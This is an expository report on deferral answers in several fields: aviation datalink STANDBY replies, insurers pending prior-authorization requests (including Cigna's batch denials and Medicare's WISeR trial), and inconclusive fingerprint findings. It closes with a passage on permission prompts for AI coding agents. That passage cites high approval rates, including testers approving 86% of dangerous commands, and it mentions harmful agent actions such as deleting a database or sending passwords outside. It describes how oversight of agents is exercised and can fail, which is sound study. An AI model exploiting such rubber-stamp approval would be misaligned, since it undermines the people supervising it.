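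Many aircraft, especially over the ocean, use a different system called FANS 1/A, in which messages can stay open indefinitely, so a forgotten STANDBY lasts until somebody notices it. Comparing STANDBY replies with and without a time limit would be useful, but published studies of the difference are hard to find.

A newer standard, ATS Baseline 2, also lacks response timers on the aircraft. IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, reports in *OPDLWG* that the next revision should address this. This is weak evidence that timers are worth having, since it shows that the people who write the standards consider the lack of timers a gap, but not how often it has caused trouble. The second edition of ICAO's manual will cover Baseline 2 and is planned for publication in the last quarter of 2026, according to ICAO's *Update on the GOLD Manual Second Edition and Key Changes* (2026).

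### When pilots should answer STANDBY

On some routes, controllers can let aircraft fly closer together because they can count on quick replies. In one ICAO example, the crew should be able to answer within one minute. In that time, each pilot should read the message separately, and then they should discuss whether to accept it. If it changes the route, they may also have to load it into the flight computer and check the result.

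According to the manual, a minute should be enough for most messages, but nobody should press the crew to answer before it has understood the message and dealt with anything more important. A crew that needs longer should send STANDBY. This reply lets controllers expect quick answers without forcing pilots to guess.

American guidance is similar. The Data Communications Implementation Team's *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2025) treats STANDBY as a third choice, with its own section alongside those on accepting and rejecting a clearance. It also lets crews decide whether to use text messaging during the cruise. *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC* (2024), from the pilots' union ALPA, advises crews to ask for the clearance by voice or reply STANDBY if answering a message would be distracting.

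But if the crew is unsure what a clearance means, ALPA recommends refusing it and then checking by voice, instead of replying STANDBY. Few other deferral options come with such clear advice about when not to use them. The advice fits the cost rule. Waiting is likely to help a distracted pilot, who will be able to deal with the message in a minute or two, but a confused pilot who waits will have the same ambiguous text to read later and needs new information from the controller. Refusing also closes the message, so nobody can accept it by mistake in the meantime.

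It is unclear how closely pilots follow the advice, because public figures are hard to find on how often they send STANDBY, how long they then take to answer, or how many of these messages time out. According to ICAO's manual, air traffic services must keep their message records for at least 30 days, and regional agencies already use such data to check reply times. Counting STANDBY replies by phase of flight would show whether crews use them mainly when they are busiest, as intended.

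Slow replies probably also add to controllers' work, since they must remember each open clearance and protect airspace for it. A crew's STANDBY may reduce that work a little, because the controller no longer has to wonder whether the crew noticed the message, but the clearance stays open.

### Sending STANDBY automatically

A pilot who is too busy to answer a message may also be too busy to press STANDBY. A European patent application, *Method and system for automatic standby response to reduce pilot workload* (2011), proposes software that starts a timer when a message arrives and sends STANDBY if the crew hasn't answered within a set time. Under the European rules, this gives the crew a new 100 seconds.

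An automatic STANDBY would save a busy crew from losing the reply buttons just as they were about to answer. But when a pilot sends STANDBY, the controller learns that somebody has seen the clearance and that the answer will take longer. An automatic STANDBY would look the same but only show that time had passed, so the controller could no longer tell whether anyone had read the message.

Suppose 100 clearances still have no final answer after 90 seconds. In 80 cases the crew has sent STANDBY and is working on an answer, and in the other 20 nobody has noticed the message. Under the present rules, the 20 unnoticed messages time out at 100 seconds and the controller calls those crews. If software sends STANDBY at 90 seconds, the controller can't tell which 20 crews to call, and their messages don't time out until 190 seconds. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 12 nautical miles in the extra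 90 seconds. If the software could renew its own STANDBY, the messages might never time out.

The automatic reply also adds little that the controller doesn't already know. In the European system, the aircraft automatically confirms that it has received a message and can display it. If that confirmation doesn't arrive within 40 seconds, the system notifies the controller. A pilot's STANDBY shows the controller that a person is dealing with the message, and automating the reply removes that information.

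A safer version would use different wording for the automatic reply, such as "no answer yet", so that the controller could still decide to call. The software could instead extend the time only after a pilot has opened the message, although a pilot might open a message without reading it.

ICAO notes that some control centres already do something similar in the other direction, automatically answering pilots' requests with STANDBY to acknowledge receipt. A crew that gets STANDBY from one of these centres can't be sure that a controller has seen its request. This is less worrying than the pilot's version because the crew keeps to its existing clearance while it waits for permission, but it could still matter if the crew wants to avoid a storm. Some FANS 1/A aircraft may also reject the final answer when it comes after a STANDBY.

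In a related American patent, *Method for Automatic Delay of Standby Message to Maximize Time for Response*, the pilot still decides whether to send STANDBY, but the software holds the message until the first timer has nearly expired. A pilot who presses the button after 20 seconds then gets almost 200 seconds in total instead of 120.

Here the STANDBY is genuine, but the controller receives it more than a minute late and has no sign until then that the crew has seen the clearance. A better design would send STANDBY at once and add 100 seconds to the time remaining instead of restarting the clock. The crew would get the same 200 seconds and have no reason to delay. But this would require changing the timers on the ground as well as in the aircraft, whereas holding the message back requires new software only in the aircraft.

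## Pended requests in health insurance

When an American health insurer "pends" a request, or puts off deciding whether to cover a treatment, the patient usually goes without the treatment while waiting. A long enough wait has the same effect as a refusal. Federal rules now limit the wait in many plans, and a missed deadline counts as a denial that the patient can appeal. Public figures mostly count approvals and denials, so it is hard to say how often a pended request ends in no treatment. Medicare's 2026 trial of AI-assisted review has no "pend" option, but hundreds of requests still stalled without a decision.

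### One request, three possible answers

Prior authorization requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. The doctor's office sends a request, and the insurer's software compares it with the coverage rules and may approve it within seconds. If the software can't settle the request, a nurse or physician who works for the insurer reviews it. That reviewer can also put off the decision, or "pend" the request, usually because a document is missing. The models of learning to defer leave out this case, in which the software defers to a person who also defers.

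In the US, the standard electronic message for these requests is the X12 278. If a doctor requests a knee scan and ten sessions of physiotherapy, the insurer's reply carries a code for each service. A1 means approved, according to X12's *Requests for Interpretation*, which also explains that an insurer can approve six sessions and refuse the other four in the same reply. X12 gives A3 as the code for a refusal. A pended service gets A4 and a reason, such as missing information, according to a technical guide from the insurer UniCare. The doctor's office then sends the documents in a separate message.

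An older version of the standard, ASC X12N's *Health Care Services Review* (2002), let an insurer approve some services immediately and pend others. The insurer in the example might approve the scan and pend the physiotherapy until it has seen the doctor's notes.

The code doesn't say how long anyone may take. That comes from an industry rule for requests that aren't urgent, CAQH CORE's *Prior Authorization & Referrals (278) Infrastructure Rule* (2022). It sets out these steps:

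1. The insurer answers within 20 seconds if it handles requests in real time, or by the second business day if it handles them in batches.
2. If it pends the request, it has two business days from the request to say what is missing. An insurer that works in real time must say so in its first answer if it already knows, for example because its published policy lists the documents.
3. The doctor's office sends the documents. It has no deadline, but if it hasn't replied after at least 15 business days, the insurer may cancel the request and must tell the office.
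4. Once the insurer has everything, including the result of any discussion between its physician and the patient's doctor, it must approve or deny within two business days.

The rule's first version, from 2015, limited only the time to the first answer, which could be an approval, a denial or a pend. An insurer could have complied by pending every request within 20 seconds and then taking as long as it liked to decide. CAQH CORE added the later limits in 2020.

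The limits are still fairly loose, because an insurer only has to meet them for 90% of its responses each month. A pended request can need three timed responses (the pend, the list of documents and the decision). If each had an independent 10% chance of being late, about 27% of such requests would have at least one late response, and the insurer would be following the rule.

### The legal deadlines

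Federal law limits how long the whole decision can take. Since January 1, 2026, insurers have had 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven calendar days to decide a standard one, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. These limits cover private Medicare plans (Medicare is the federal program mainly for people over 65) and the Medicaid and CHIP programs for people on low incomes and for children. Private Medicare plans previously had 14 days for a standard request, according to the consultancy BHM Healthcare Solutions. Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace still have 15 days, and employers' plans follow separate rules.

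Insurers can sometimes extend the deadline for deciding a request. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma's *We're Reducing Prior Authorization Response Times for Medicare Members* (2025) tells doctors that the insurer may add up to 14 days if the patient or doctor asks for more time, or if the insurer has asked for more clinical information. A standard request can therefore take 21 days. In Medicaid, the insurer must justify an extension and tell the patient the reason for the delay and how to appeal, according to the National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization and Medicaid* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group.

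These limits are stricter than the industry rule in one respect. Fifteen business days is three weeks, so a plan with a 21-day legal limit will normally have to approve or deny a request before the industry rule allows the plan to cancel it.

If a private Medicare or Medicaid plan misses the deadline, federal regulations treat the request as denied. This lets the patient appeal, but a patient who has already waited three weeks must now go through an appeal to get the treatment covered. Some states have chosen the opposite default for the insurers they regulate. If the insurer misses the deadline, the request is treated as approved and the insurer has to cover the treatment.

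A shorter deadline could also lead to more denials. An insurer that still lacks a document on the seventh day has to extend the deadline, deny the request, or approve it without the document. Meridian, another insurer, asks doctors in its *CMS Prior Authorization Change Summary* (2025) to send all the clinical information with the request because it now has less time to ask for it. This is reasonable, but it means more work for doctors' offices, and those that don't send everything may get more denials.

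### Who pays for the wait

A doctor who snoozes an alert may have to deal with it again later the same day. When an insurer pends a request, it takes on some extra paperwork, but the patient bears the pain, the lost work and sometimes a worsening illness. Deferring can therefore look worthwhile to the insurer over a wider range of risks. With the values in the folder example, deferring was the best choice for risks between 4% and 60%, but a reviewer who bore only a tenth of the burden of waiting would want to defer between 0.4% and 96%.

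The insurer may even gain from the delay, because it keeps the money while the patient waits, and keeps it for good if the patient gives up. In the American Medical Association's annual survey of 1,000 doctors, about four in five say that prior authorization at least sometimes leads patients to abandon a treatment. The survey doesn't measure how often this happens, since "at least sometimes" could mean one patient a year, and the association campaigns to reduce prior authorization.

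Requests that lapse can also make an insurer's record look better than it is. Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests. It approves 800 at once, denies 50 and pends 150. Of the pended requests, it later approves 100 and denies 20, and the other 30 lapse because the doctor's office never replies. If the plan counts only final decisions, its denial rate is 70 of 970, or 7.2%. But 100 of the 1,000 patients, or 10%, have no approval. Some of the 30 patients whose requests lapsed may have recovered or changed their minds, so not every lapsed request amounts to a denial, and the denial rate alone can't show how many do.

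The health policy organization KFF calculated from federal data that private Medicare plans handled nearly 50 million requests in 2023 and fully or partly denied 6.4% of them. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they appealed, or about one in ten of all denials. These figures don't show how many requests the insurers pended first, or for how long.

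Insurers had to publish their own figures for the first time by March 31, 2026, according to the billing company ASP RCM Solutions. These include average and median decision times, which should help identify plans that are slow overall. Insurers must also report the share of requests they approved after extending the deadline, but not the share they denied after extending it, which would be more useful here. Because the first figures cover 2025, they can't show whether the seven-day limit has made a difference.

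Insurers can reasonably reply that they would often deny an incomplete request if they didn't pend it. If the doctor forgot to attach a scan, asking for it is better than denying the request. The appeal success rate of about 82% gives this argument some support. It might mean that insurers often deny requests wrongly, but it could also mean that doctors often send the missing evidence only when they appeal. In those cases, a pend would have reached the same result sooner, provided that the insurer said what it needed.

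The reply is correct only if something really is missing. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported on a sample of denials by 15 large Medicare insurers in one week of June 2019. It found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some of these cases the insurer said the request lacked documentation, but the inspector general's reviewers thought the records already in the file were enough. The sample contained only denials, but insurers could presumably also overlook documents when they pend requests.

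A pend works as an undeclared denial when the insurer asks for something it doesn't need or already has, or when it doesn't say what it needs. A pend is much easier to defend when the insurer names a missing document and sets a firm deadline. Someone has to read the file to tell the two apart.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

An insurer can avoid pending a request by refusing it at once. In 2023 the newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These requests were for care that patients had already received, not for prior authorization, so the denials left patients with unexpected bills rather than delaying their treatment.

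The software, PxDx, flags a claim when the diagnosis doesn't match the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it. Doctors then sign off on the denials in batches, according to former employees' accounts from the investigation, which Consumer Action (2023) quotes. Batch approval probably explains the average of 1.2 seconds per denial, since a doctor could reach it by approving 50 denials in one minute. At that rate, doctors would have spent about 100 hours on the two months of denials. At four minutes each, the time that the Los Angeles court attorneys spend on a case, they would have spent 20,000 hours.

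Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported that Cigna's system let doctors sign off on rejections without opening the patient's file. If so, the doctor's signature met the formal requirement without adding a second opinion.

Cigna replied publicly that it uses technology to check the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, according to The Hospitalist. In its court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions broke the federal law on employee benefit plans. Paying doctors faster is a good reason to automate approvals but a weaker reason to automate refusals. A mismatched code may be a typing error or an unusual case, and the obvious response is to ask for the record.

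Asking for more information would have taken Cigna staff time, whereas a denial left it to the patient to object. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than appeal. Health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to federal data reported by PBS.

Members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California in 2023. In 2025 a judge let some of them proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members and competed unfairly (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). In allowing these claims, the judge relied partly on Cigna's requirement that a doctor assess whether care was needed. The judge dismissed other claims, and for some plaintiffs dismissed the breach and unfair competition claims as well.

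The court has not yet decided whether Cigna did anything wrong. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) gave the plaintiffs until August 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and both sides until January 2027 to finish with expert witnesses, though the court has since extended some deadlines. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August, the two sides were still gathering evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were to testify once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

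### Medicare's trial has no "pend" answer

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives them four possible answers:

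| Answer | When the company gives it | What the doctor can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm | The request meets Medicare's rules | Treat the patient within 120 days |
| Partly affirm | Only some of the services meet them | Resubmit the rest |
| Non-affirm | The request doesn't meet the rules, or has errors or gaps | Resubmit as often as necessary, or treat anyway |
| Dismiss | Patient details are missing, or the request is a duplicate or outside the trial | Send a new request, if the trial applies |

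None of these leaves the request open. By contrast, CMS's *Prior Authorization API* lists "request additional information" as one of three responses permitted under the newer rules for private Medicare plans. In WISeR, a request with a missing scan can get a non-affirmation, the outcome insurers say pending avoids.

The difference in waiting time is small if everyone keeps to the time limits. For example, if a doctor sends an incomplete request on a Monday and needs two working days to find the missing document, an insurer following the industry rule asks for it by Wednesday, gets it on Friday and decides by the following Tuesday, eight days after the request. A WISeR company normally has three days, so it refuses the request by Thursday, receives a new version the next Monday and decides by that Thursday, ten days after the first request.

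A refusal, called a non-affirmation, has some advantages for the patient. The patient gets a copy, and the doctor gets a detailed explanation and can ask to discuss the case with a reviewing clinician. The company must decide within 24 hours of that discussion. But the patient can't appeal a non-affirmation directly. The doctor first has to provide the treatment and bill Medicare, which will refuse to pay. The usual appeal rights apply only after that refusal, so a patient who can't risk the bill may never be able to appeal.

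Software can't refuse a request by itself. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician must review every non-affirmation, and the goal is automatic approval where possible. Refusing therefore takes more of the company's time than approving, which should discourage careless refusals. But the companies also have an incentive to refuse, because they get a share of the money that Medicare saves. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, found that the calculation uses "requests that did not result in a paid claim". These could include requests for patients who gave up after a wrong refusal. CMS audits decisions, cuts the pay of inaccurate companies and takes back the payment if a patient wins on appeal, but this last safeguard works only for patients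 who appeal.

Doctors can also skip prior authorization, treat the patient and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. This route does have something like a pend, in which the company asks for the records and the doctor has 45 days to send them. The wait costs the doctor money but doesn't delay treatment, so a long deadline harms the patient much less here.

Requests were still delayed. On February 6, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, according to letters that Hanson describes. Later that month, CMS told Zyter, in Arizona, that it had learned the company had sent no decision letters. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical problems, and said its workflows were meeting the deadlines by the end of February.

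An unsent letter is worse for the patient than a pend, because nobody has asked the doctor for anything and the doctor can't speed it up. If the doctor sends the request again, the second one can be dismissed as a duplicate. The *WISeR* portal of Virtix Health, the Washington company, has a "Pending" label, but it only means that the company has received the case and is checking it.

These backlogs look more like poor preparation than a strategy, since a company presumably earns nothing from a request until it refuses it. It is less clear how much harm they did. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the trial has caused widespread delays and denials, and that there are reports of harm to patients. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the campaign group that sued to get the records. Tahir (2026) reports in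 *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials said that prior authorization can help reduce fraud and contain costs.

The most specific figures come from an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. According to Hanson, the hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. The state's hospital association ran the survey, and its members aren't neutral either, because they lose money when Medicare refuses to pay. But eight weeks is much longer than three days, even allowing for some exaggeration and several rounds of resubmission.

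In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the trial, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a proposal to repeal the trial. The temporary law that keeps it funded expires on December 11, 2026.

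## Inconclusive findings in fingerprint comparison

Fingerprint examiners who can't tell whether two prints match may answer "inconclusive". In two large tests, examiners almost never matched a print to the wrong person, but they left between 11% and 31% of comparisons unresolved. The researchers knew whether each pair of prints matched, so they could count the mistakes, which wasn't possible in the hospital alert studies. Unlike a snoozed alert, an inconclusive finding is usually final.

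### From a database search to an answer

When police find a print at a crime scene, software can search a database for the prints that most resemble it, but it only proposes candidates. An examiner first decides whether the crime-scene print is clear enough to use, and stops if it has "no value". Otherwise the examiner compares it with a candidate and reports an identification (the same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or an inconclusive finding (too little information to say).

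*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports that professional guidelines required a second examiner to verify identifications but made this optional for exclusions and inconclusive findings. An overcautious inconclusive finding could therefore stand without anyone else looking at the prints.

Some inconclusive findings could be deferrals instead. Examiners in the 2011 study had to give a reason for each inconclusive finding, and one option was that the two prints showed different parts of the finger. In that case, the examiner could defer the comparison until police take a fuller set of prints from the suspect. Deferral would not help if the crime-scene print is too smudged, because new prints from the suspect would not make it clearer.

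### Two tests with known answers

Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. The researchers made the non-matching pairs difficult by using close results from searches of an FBI database covering more than 58 million people. The examiners judged the crime-scene print to have no value in 23% of their 17,121 decisions.

The current evidence comes from *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), which used candidates from the FBI's newer and larger search system and collected 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports that each examiner was assigned 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs but didn't know the proportion.

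The table leaves out prints of no value. The 2011 figures also leave out prints that the examiner considered good enough only to rule somebody out.

| Answer | Matching pairs, 2011 | Matching pairs, 2025 | Non-matching pairs, 2011 | Non-matching pairs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 61.4% | 74.3% | 0.1% (wrong) | 0.2% (wrong) |
| Exclusion | 7.5% (wrong) | 5.0% (wrong) | 88.7% | 84.2% |
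| Inconclusive | 31.1% | 20.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |

The published percentages for 2025 are mostly lower because they count no-value answers in the total. With those answers included, examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of matching pairs, and were inconclusive on 17.5% of matching pairs and 12.9% of non-matching pairs.

The two studies used different prints, and the 2011 set deliberately included many poor ones, so the fall from 31% to 21% does not show progress. The larger database can supply strangers' prints that look more alike, but Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that this had raised the rate of wrong identifications.

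Wrong identifications were concentrated in a few people. Five examiners made all six in the 2011 study, and one participant made most of those in the 2025 study. No two examiners made the same wrong identification in either study, so an independent second examiner would probably catch nearly all of them. Wrong exclusions were much more widespread. In the 2011 study, 85% of examiners made at least one.

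Ulery and colleagues partly attribute this imbalance to a professional culture that treats a wrong identification as the more serious error. Under the cost rule, that view gives examiners a good reason to demand very strong evidence before answering "identification" and to answer "inconclusive" on many pairs that probably match.

### How many mistakes does the option prevent?

Neither study included a group of examiners who had to choose between identification and exclusion, so the effect of allowing "inconclusive" as a third answer has to be estimated. In about 6.2% of comparisons in the 2011 study, the examiner answered "inconclusive" but noted that the prints had features in common. Of these pairs, 80.6% matched.

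If the examiners had called all of these inconclusive findings identifications, they would have made about 500 more correct identifications and about 120 more wrong ones. The share of matching pairs they identified would have risen from 61% to 70%, but wrong identifications would have risen from 0.1% to about 3% of non-matching pairs. Four additional correct identifications for each additional wrong one is far too few when a wrong one can send someone to prison.

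This is only a rough guide, because examiners without a third option would presumably have called some of these pairs exclusions. A better test would first ask for a yes-or-no answer, then ask whether the examiner would report the comparison as inconclusive in a real case. Mattijssen and colleagues used this design in a 2020 study of firearms examiners, according to *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025).

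### A second look seven months later

Fingerprint researchers have measured what people decide when they see the same case again, which the hospital studies did not fully report. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of the original examiners after about seven months, without telling them they had seen the prints before (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012).

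The results below cover randomly chosen pairs that the examiner did not get wrong the first time. "No conclusion" includes both inconclusive and no-value answers.

| First answer | Number | Same answer again | Changed to the right conclusion | Changed to a wrong conclusion | Changed to no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conclusion, matching pair | 527 | 479 (91%) | 33 | 15 | – |
| No conclusion, non-matching pair | 175 | 128 (73%) | 47 | 0 | – |
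| Correct identification | 265 | 236 (89%) | – | 9 | 20 |
| Correct exclusion | 470 | 426 (91%) | – | 0 | 44 |

On the second look, examiners settled 95 of the 702 unresolved comparisons, 80 of them correctly. But they also failed to repeat 73 earlier correct conclusions, so the total number of correct conclusions rose only from 735 to 742. This is good evidence that looking again achieves little without new information. The result slightly understates the benefit of a second look, because the sample left out the examiners' original mistakes. In a separate retest of 226 wrong exclusions, examiners repeated only 30%.

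Examiners also often disagreed about whether a print contained enough information. In 2011, individual examiners reached a conclusion on 15% to 64% of the matching pairs they saw, and on 7% to 96% of the non-matching ones. Some of that spread is due to chance, since each examiner saw a small, different set of pairs. But in 23% of decisions about matching pairs, the examiner failed to make an identification that at least one other examiner had made.

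The 2012 analysis suggests that much of this disagreement comes from borderline prints. Examiners changed their own answers mostly on the pairs that divided the group, and on non-matching pairs they contradicted their own earlier answers about 70% as often as they contradicted each other. An examiner whose judgment is close to the threshold may decide differently on different days.

### How scoring changes the error rate

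An American judge deciding whether to admit forensic evidence should ordinarily consider the method's error rate, as *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains. The rate would be simple to calculate if there were only two possible answers, but examiners can also answer "inconclusive", so it depends on how researchers treat those answers.

A hypothetical examiner sees 100 matching pairs and answers identification on 60, exclusion on 8 and inconclusive on 32. The examiner then becomes more cautious and switches 20 of the identifications and 4 of the wrong exclusions to inconclusive.

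| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 8 of 68, or 11.8% | 4 of 44, or 9.1% |
| Counted as correct | 8 of 100, or 8% | 4 of 100, or 4% |
| Counted as errors | 40 of 100, or 40% | 60 of 100, or 60% |

The cautious examiner loses a third of the correct identifications but scores better under two of the three methods. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would score perfectly under the second method.

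Luby and Kadane applied the same methods to the 2011 data. The error rate on matching pairs was 7.5% with inconclusive answers counted as correct, 14.2% with them left out and 55% with them counted as errors. On non-matching pairs, the corresponding rates were 0.1%, 0.2% and 21%. The 55% and 21% figures are higher than the earlier table would give because Luby and Kadane included prints that examiners thought good enough only for an exclusion, and these mostly led to inconclusive answers.

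### Which method is right?

Forensic black-box studies almost always count inconclusive answers as correct, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022). This makes sense when a print contains too little information for a conclusion, because "inconclusive" is then the right answer. For 38% of the matching pairs in a 2011 study, every examiner who saw the pair declined to reach a usable conclusion. Marking all of those answers wrong would reward guessing, which courts should want to avoid.

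The case for leaving inconclusive findings out of error rates is that an examiner who reports one makes no claim about who left the print, so the finding can't be false. A jury that hears "identification" mainly wants to know how often identifications are correct. In a 2011 study, 99.8% of them were, and inconclusive findings don't affect that figure. It would be lower, though, if fewer of the pairs compared had matched.

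Critics reply that inconclusive findings can do harm. If an examiner could have excluded a suspect but didn't, an innocent person may remain under suspicion. Luby and Kadane cite a report that prosecutors may use inconclusive results as evidence of guilt. *The Neglected Error* (2024) warns that calling a non-identification inconclusive, instead of ruling out a match, can artificially lower the rate of wrong exclusions. Ulery and colleagues don't count inconclusive answers as errors, but they write that an examiner who gives them frequently "fails to serve justice".

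*How to make better forensic decisions* goes further and calls the logic of the "inconclusive" option flawed. Like the reviewer in the folder example, an examiner who can answer "inconclusive" decides only the clearer cases, so a test mostly measures performance on those. This is a fair objection to how researchers measure skill, but a less persuasive reason to make examiners guess in real cases.

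Some researchers count inconclusive answers as neither correct nor errors. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) defends a handwriting study that did this. The approach works if readers see both the error rate and the rate of correct answers, since the overcautious examiner's correct identifications would fall from 60% to 40%, but it works badly if a court hears only the error rate.

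Luby and Kadane instead try to separate overcautious examiners from bad prints. They compare how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies between examiners with how much it varies between pairs of prints:

share due to examiners = examiner variance / (examiner variance + print variance)

The share of inconclusive answers attributed to the examiners is 100% if two examiners out of eight always answer "inconclusive" and the others never do. It is zero if all eight answer "inconclusive" on the same quarter of the pairs. A statistical model that allows for examiners having seen different prints attributes 7% of inconclusive answers on matching pairs to the examiners, and 20% on non-matching pairs. Counting only those shares as failures gives failure rates of 10.6% on matching pairs and 4.2% on non-matching pairs.

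A rougher calculation gives a similar result for matching pairs. About 63% of decisions on these pairs ended without a conclusion, and in 4.8% examiners failed to make an identification that most of their colleagues had made. Even if none of that 4.8% were wrong exclusions, only about one in thirteen of the unresolved answers was clearly avoidable by this standard. Neither method can detect excessive caution across the whole profession, because examiners would then agree with one another and their unresolved answers would be attributed to the prints.

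*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), by Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST, proposes asking separately whether the examiner followed the method and how well the method distinguishes matching pairs from non-matching ones. Lund told Forensic Magazine, in *How to Handle Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates*, that error rates are suitable only if all cases seem equally hard and experts must answer yes or no.

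This seems the most sensible approach, because a full table of answers shows both the mistakes and what examiners give up to avoid them. But American laboratories have no common rule for how much detail is enough, so it is hard to check whether an examiner followed the method. Examiners develop personal thresholds instead, and a judge still can't tell whether a particular inconclusive finding was justified.

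### Pressure at work and in tests

There is some evidence that stressed examiners reach fewer inconclusive findings. In *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025) gave 56 examiners borderline pairs of prints, all of which matched. Examiners who reported more chronic stress made more identifications, as did those with a stronger dislike of uncertainty.

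The link with stress was weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation between examiners, and it only just reached statistical significance in a study that tested several links. Heavy caseloads are a major source of stress for examiners, but the questionnaire also covered other sources, such as social isolation, so it didn't measure caseload pressure directly. Because every pair matched, the extra identifications were all correct, and the study didn't test whether the same examiners would also identify more of the wrong people.

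*How time pressure and fingerprint complexity affect fingerprint examiner performance* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of hurry more directly and found that time pressure reduced mistakes on easier comparisons but made examiners less accurate on harder ones. If haste harms accuracy on hard prints, examiners most need the option to answer "inconclusive" on those prints.

Casework records could show whether examiners report inconclusive findings more often when a backlog builds up. The forensic statistics center CSAFE describes a study of 20,494 prints that 17 examiners in Houston handled in 2018, or about 1,200 each. Such records are large enough to show changes over time, but nobody knows the true answers, so they can't show whether the additional inconclusive findings were justified.

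The tests have the opposite weakness, since examiners knew they were taking part in research. Luby and Kadane suggest that some may have been more cautious than usual, because a low rate of wrong identifications would help their profession's reputation. In the 2011 test, examiners also couldn't return to an earlier comparison, whereas in real work they might revisit a difficult print or ask a colleague. Both differences would make inconclusive answers more common in tests than in casework.

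Examiners could be more willing to reach a conclusion in a test than in casework, because a test result can't send anyone to prison. Researchers could check this by mixing test prints into ordinary casework without telling the examiners, though Ulery and colleagues warn that doing so may be infeasible for agencies that mostly handle physical evidence.

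## Approving an AI coding agent's actions one by one

Someone supervising an AI coding agent usually has to approve or reject each action, with no equivalent of the "inconclusive" answer available to a fingerprint examiner. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests. In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. A "later" button could have helped only the testers who noticed something odd, and nobody knows how many did. The makers of the main products are now handing most of these decisions to automated checks.

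### What the agent asks, and the possible answers

A coding agent is an AI system that programs on a user's behalf. If a user asks it to fix a bug, it reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs commands to test the result, and repeats this until the program works. Some of these actions can do harm that nobody would see by reading the finished code, such as a command that deletes a database or sends a password to an outside server.

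Permission prompts let the user stop a coding agent's action before it happens. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. It asks when it needs to go outside those limits, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

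The answers below come from Anthropic's and GitHub's documentation, OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, and, for the code editor Cursor, a reply in the forum thread *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*.

| Product | Ways to approve | Ways to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to automated checking | No, with or without a comment |
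| GitHub Copilot CLI | Yes; yes, for the rest of the session | No, and tell Copilot what to do differently |
| Cursor | Run once; always run this command | Skip |
| Codex | Accept | Decline; for some connected apps, also cancel |

The approval prompts don't let the user postpone a decision. A tired user of Claude Code can, however, choose "don't ask again", which can save a rule that applies to every future session in the same project.

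Users can improvise a deferral by leaving the prompt unanswered, but the task stalls while the agent waits. In Claude Code they can also refuse with a comment, such as "do the other files first and ask me again after lunch". The agent then carries on working, whereas a bare "No" normally stops it. But the software records a denial, and the request comes back only if the agent makes it again. Programmers can build a proper deferral into software that runs Claude Code, but users have no button for it.

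One Claude Code prompt comes close to offering a deferral option. When the agent first tries to read a file outside the project, the answers include "No, and ask again next time" and "Yes, but ask again next time". Both settle the current request and defer only the decision about a general rule.

### Why people reject plans but not commands

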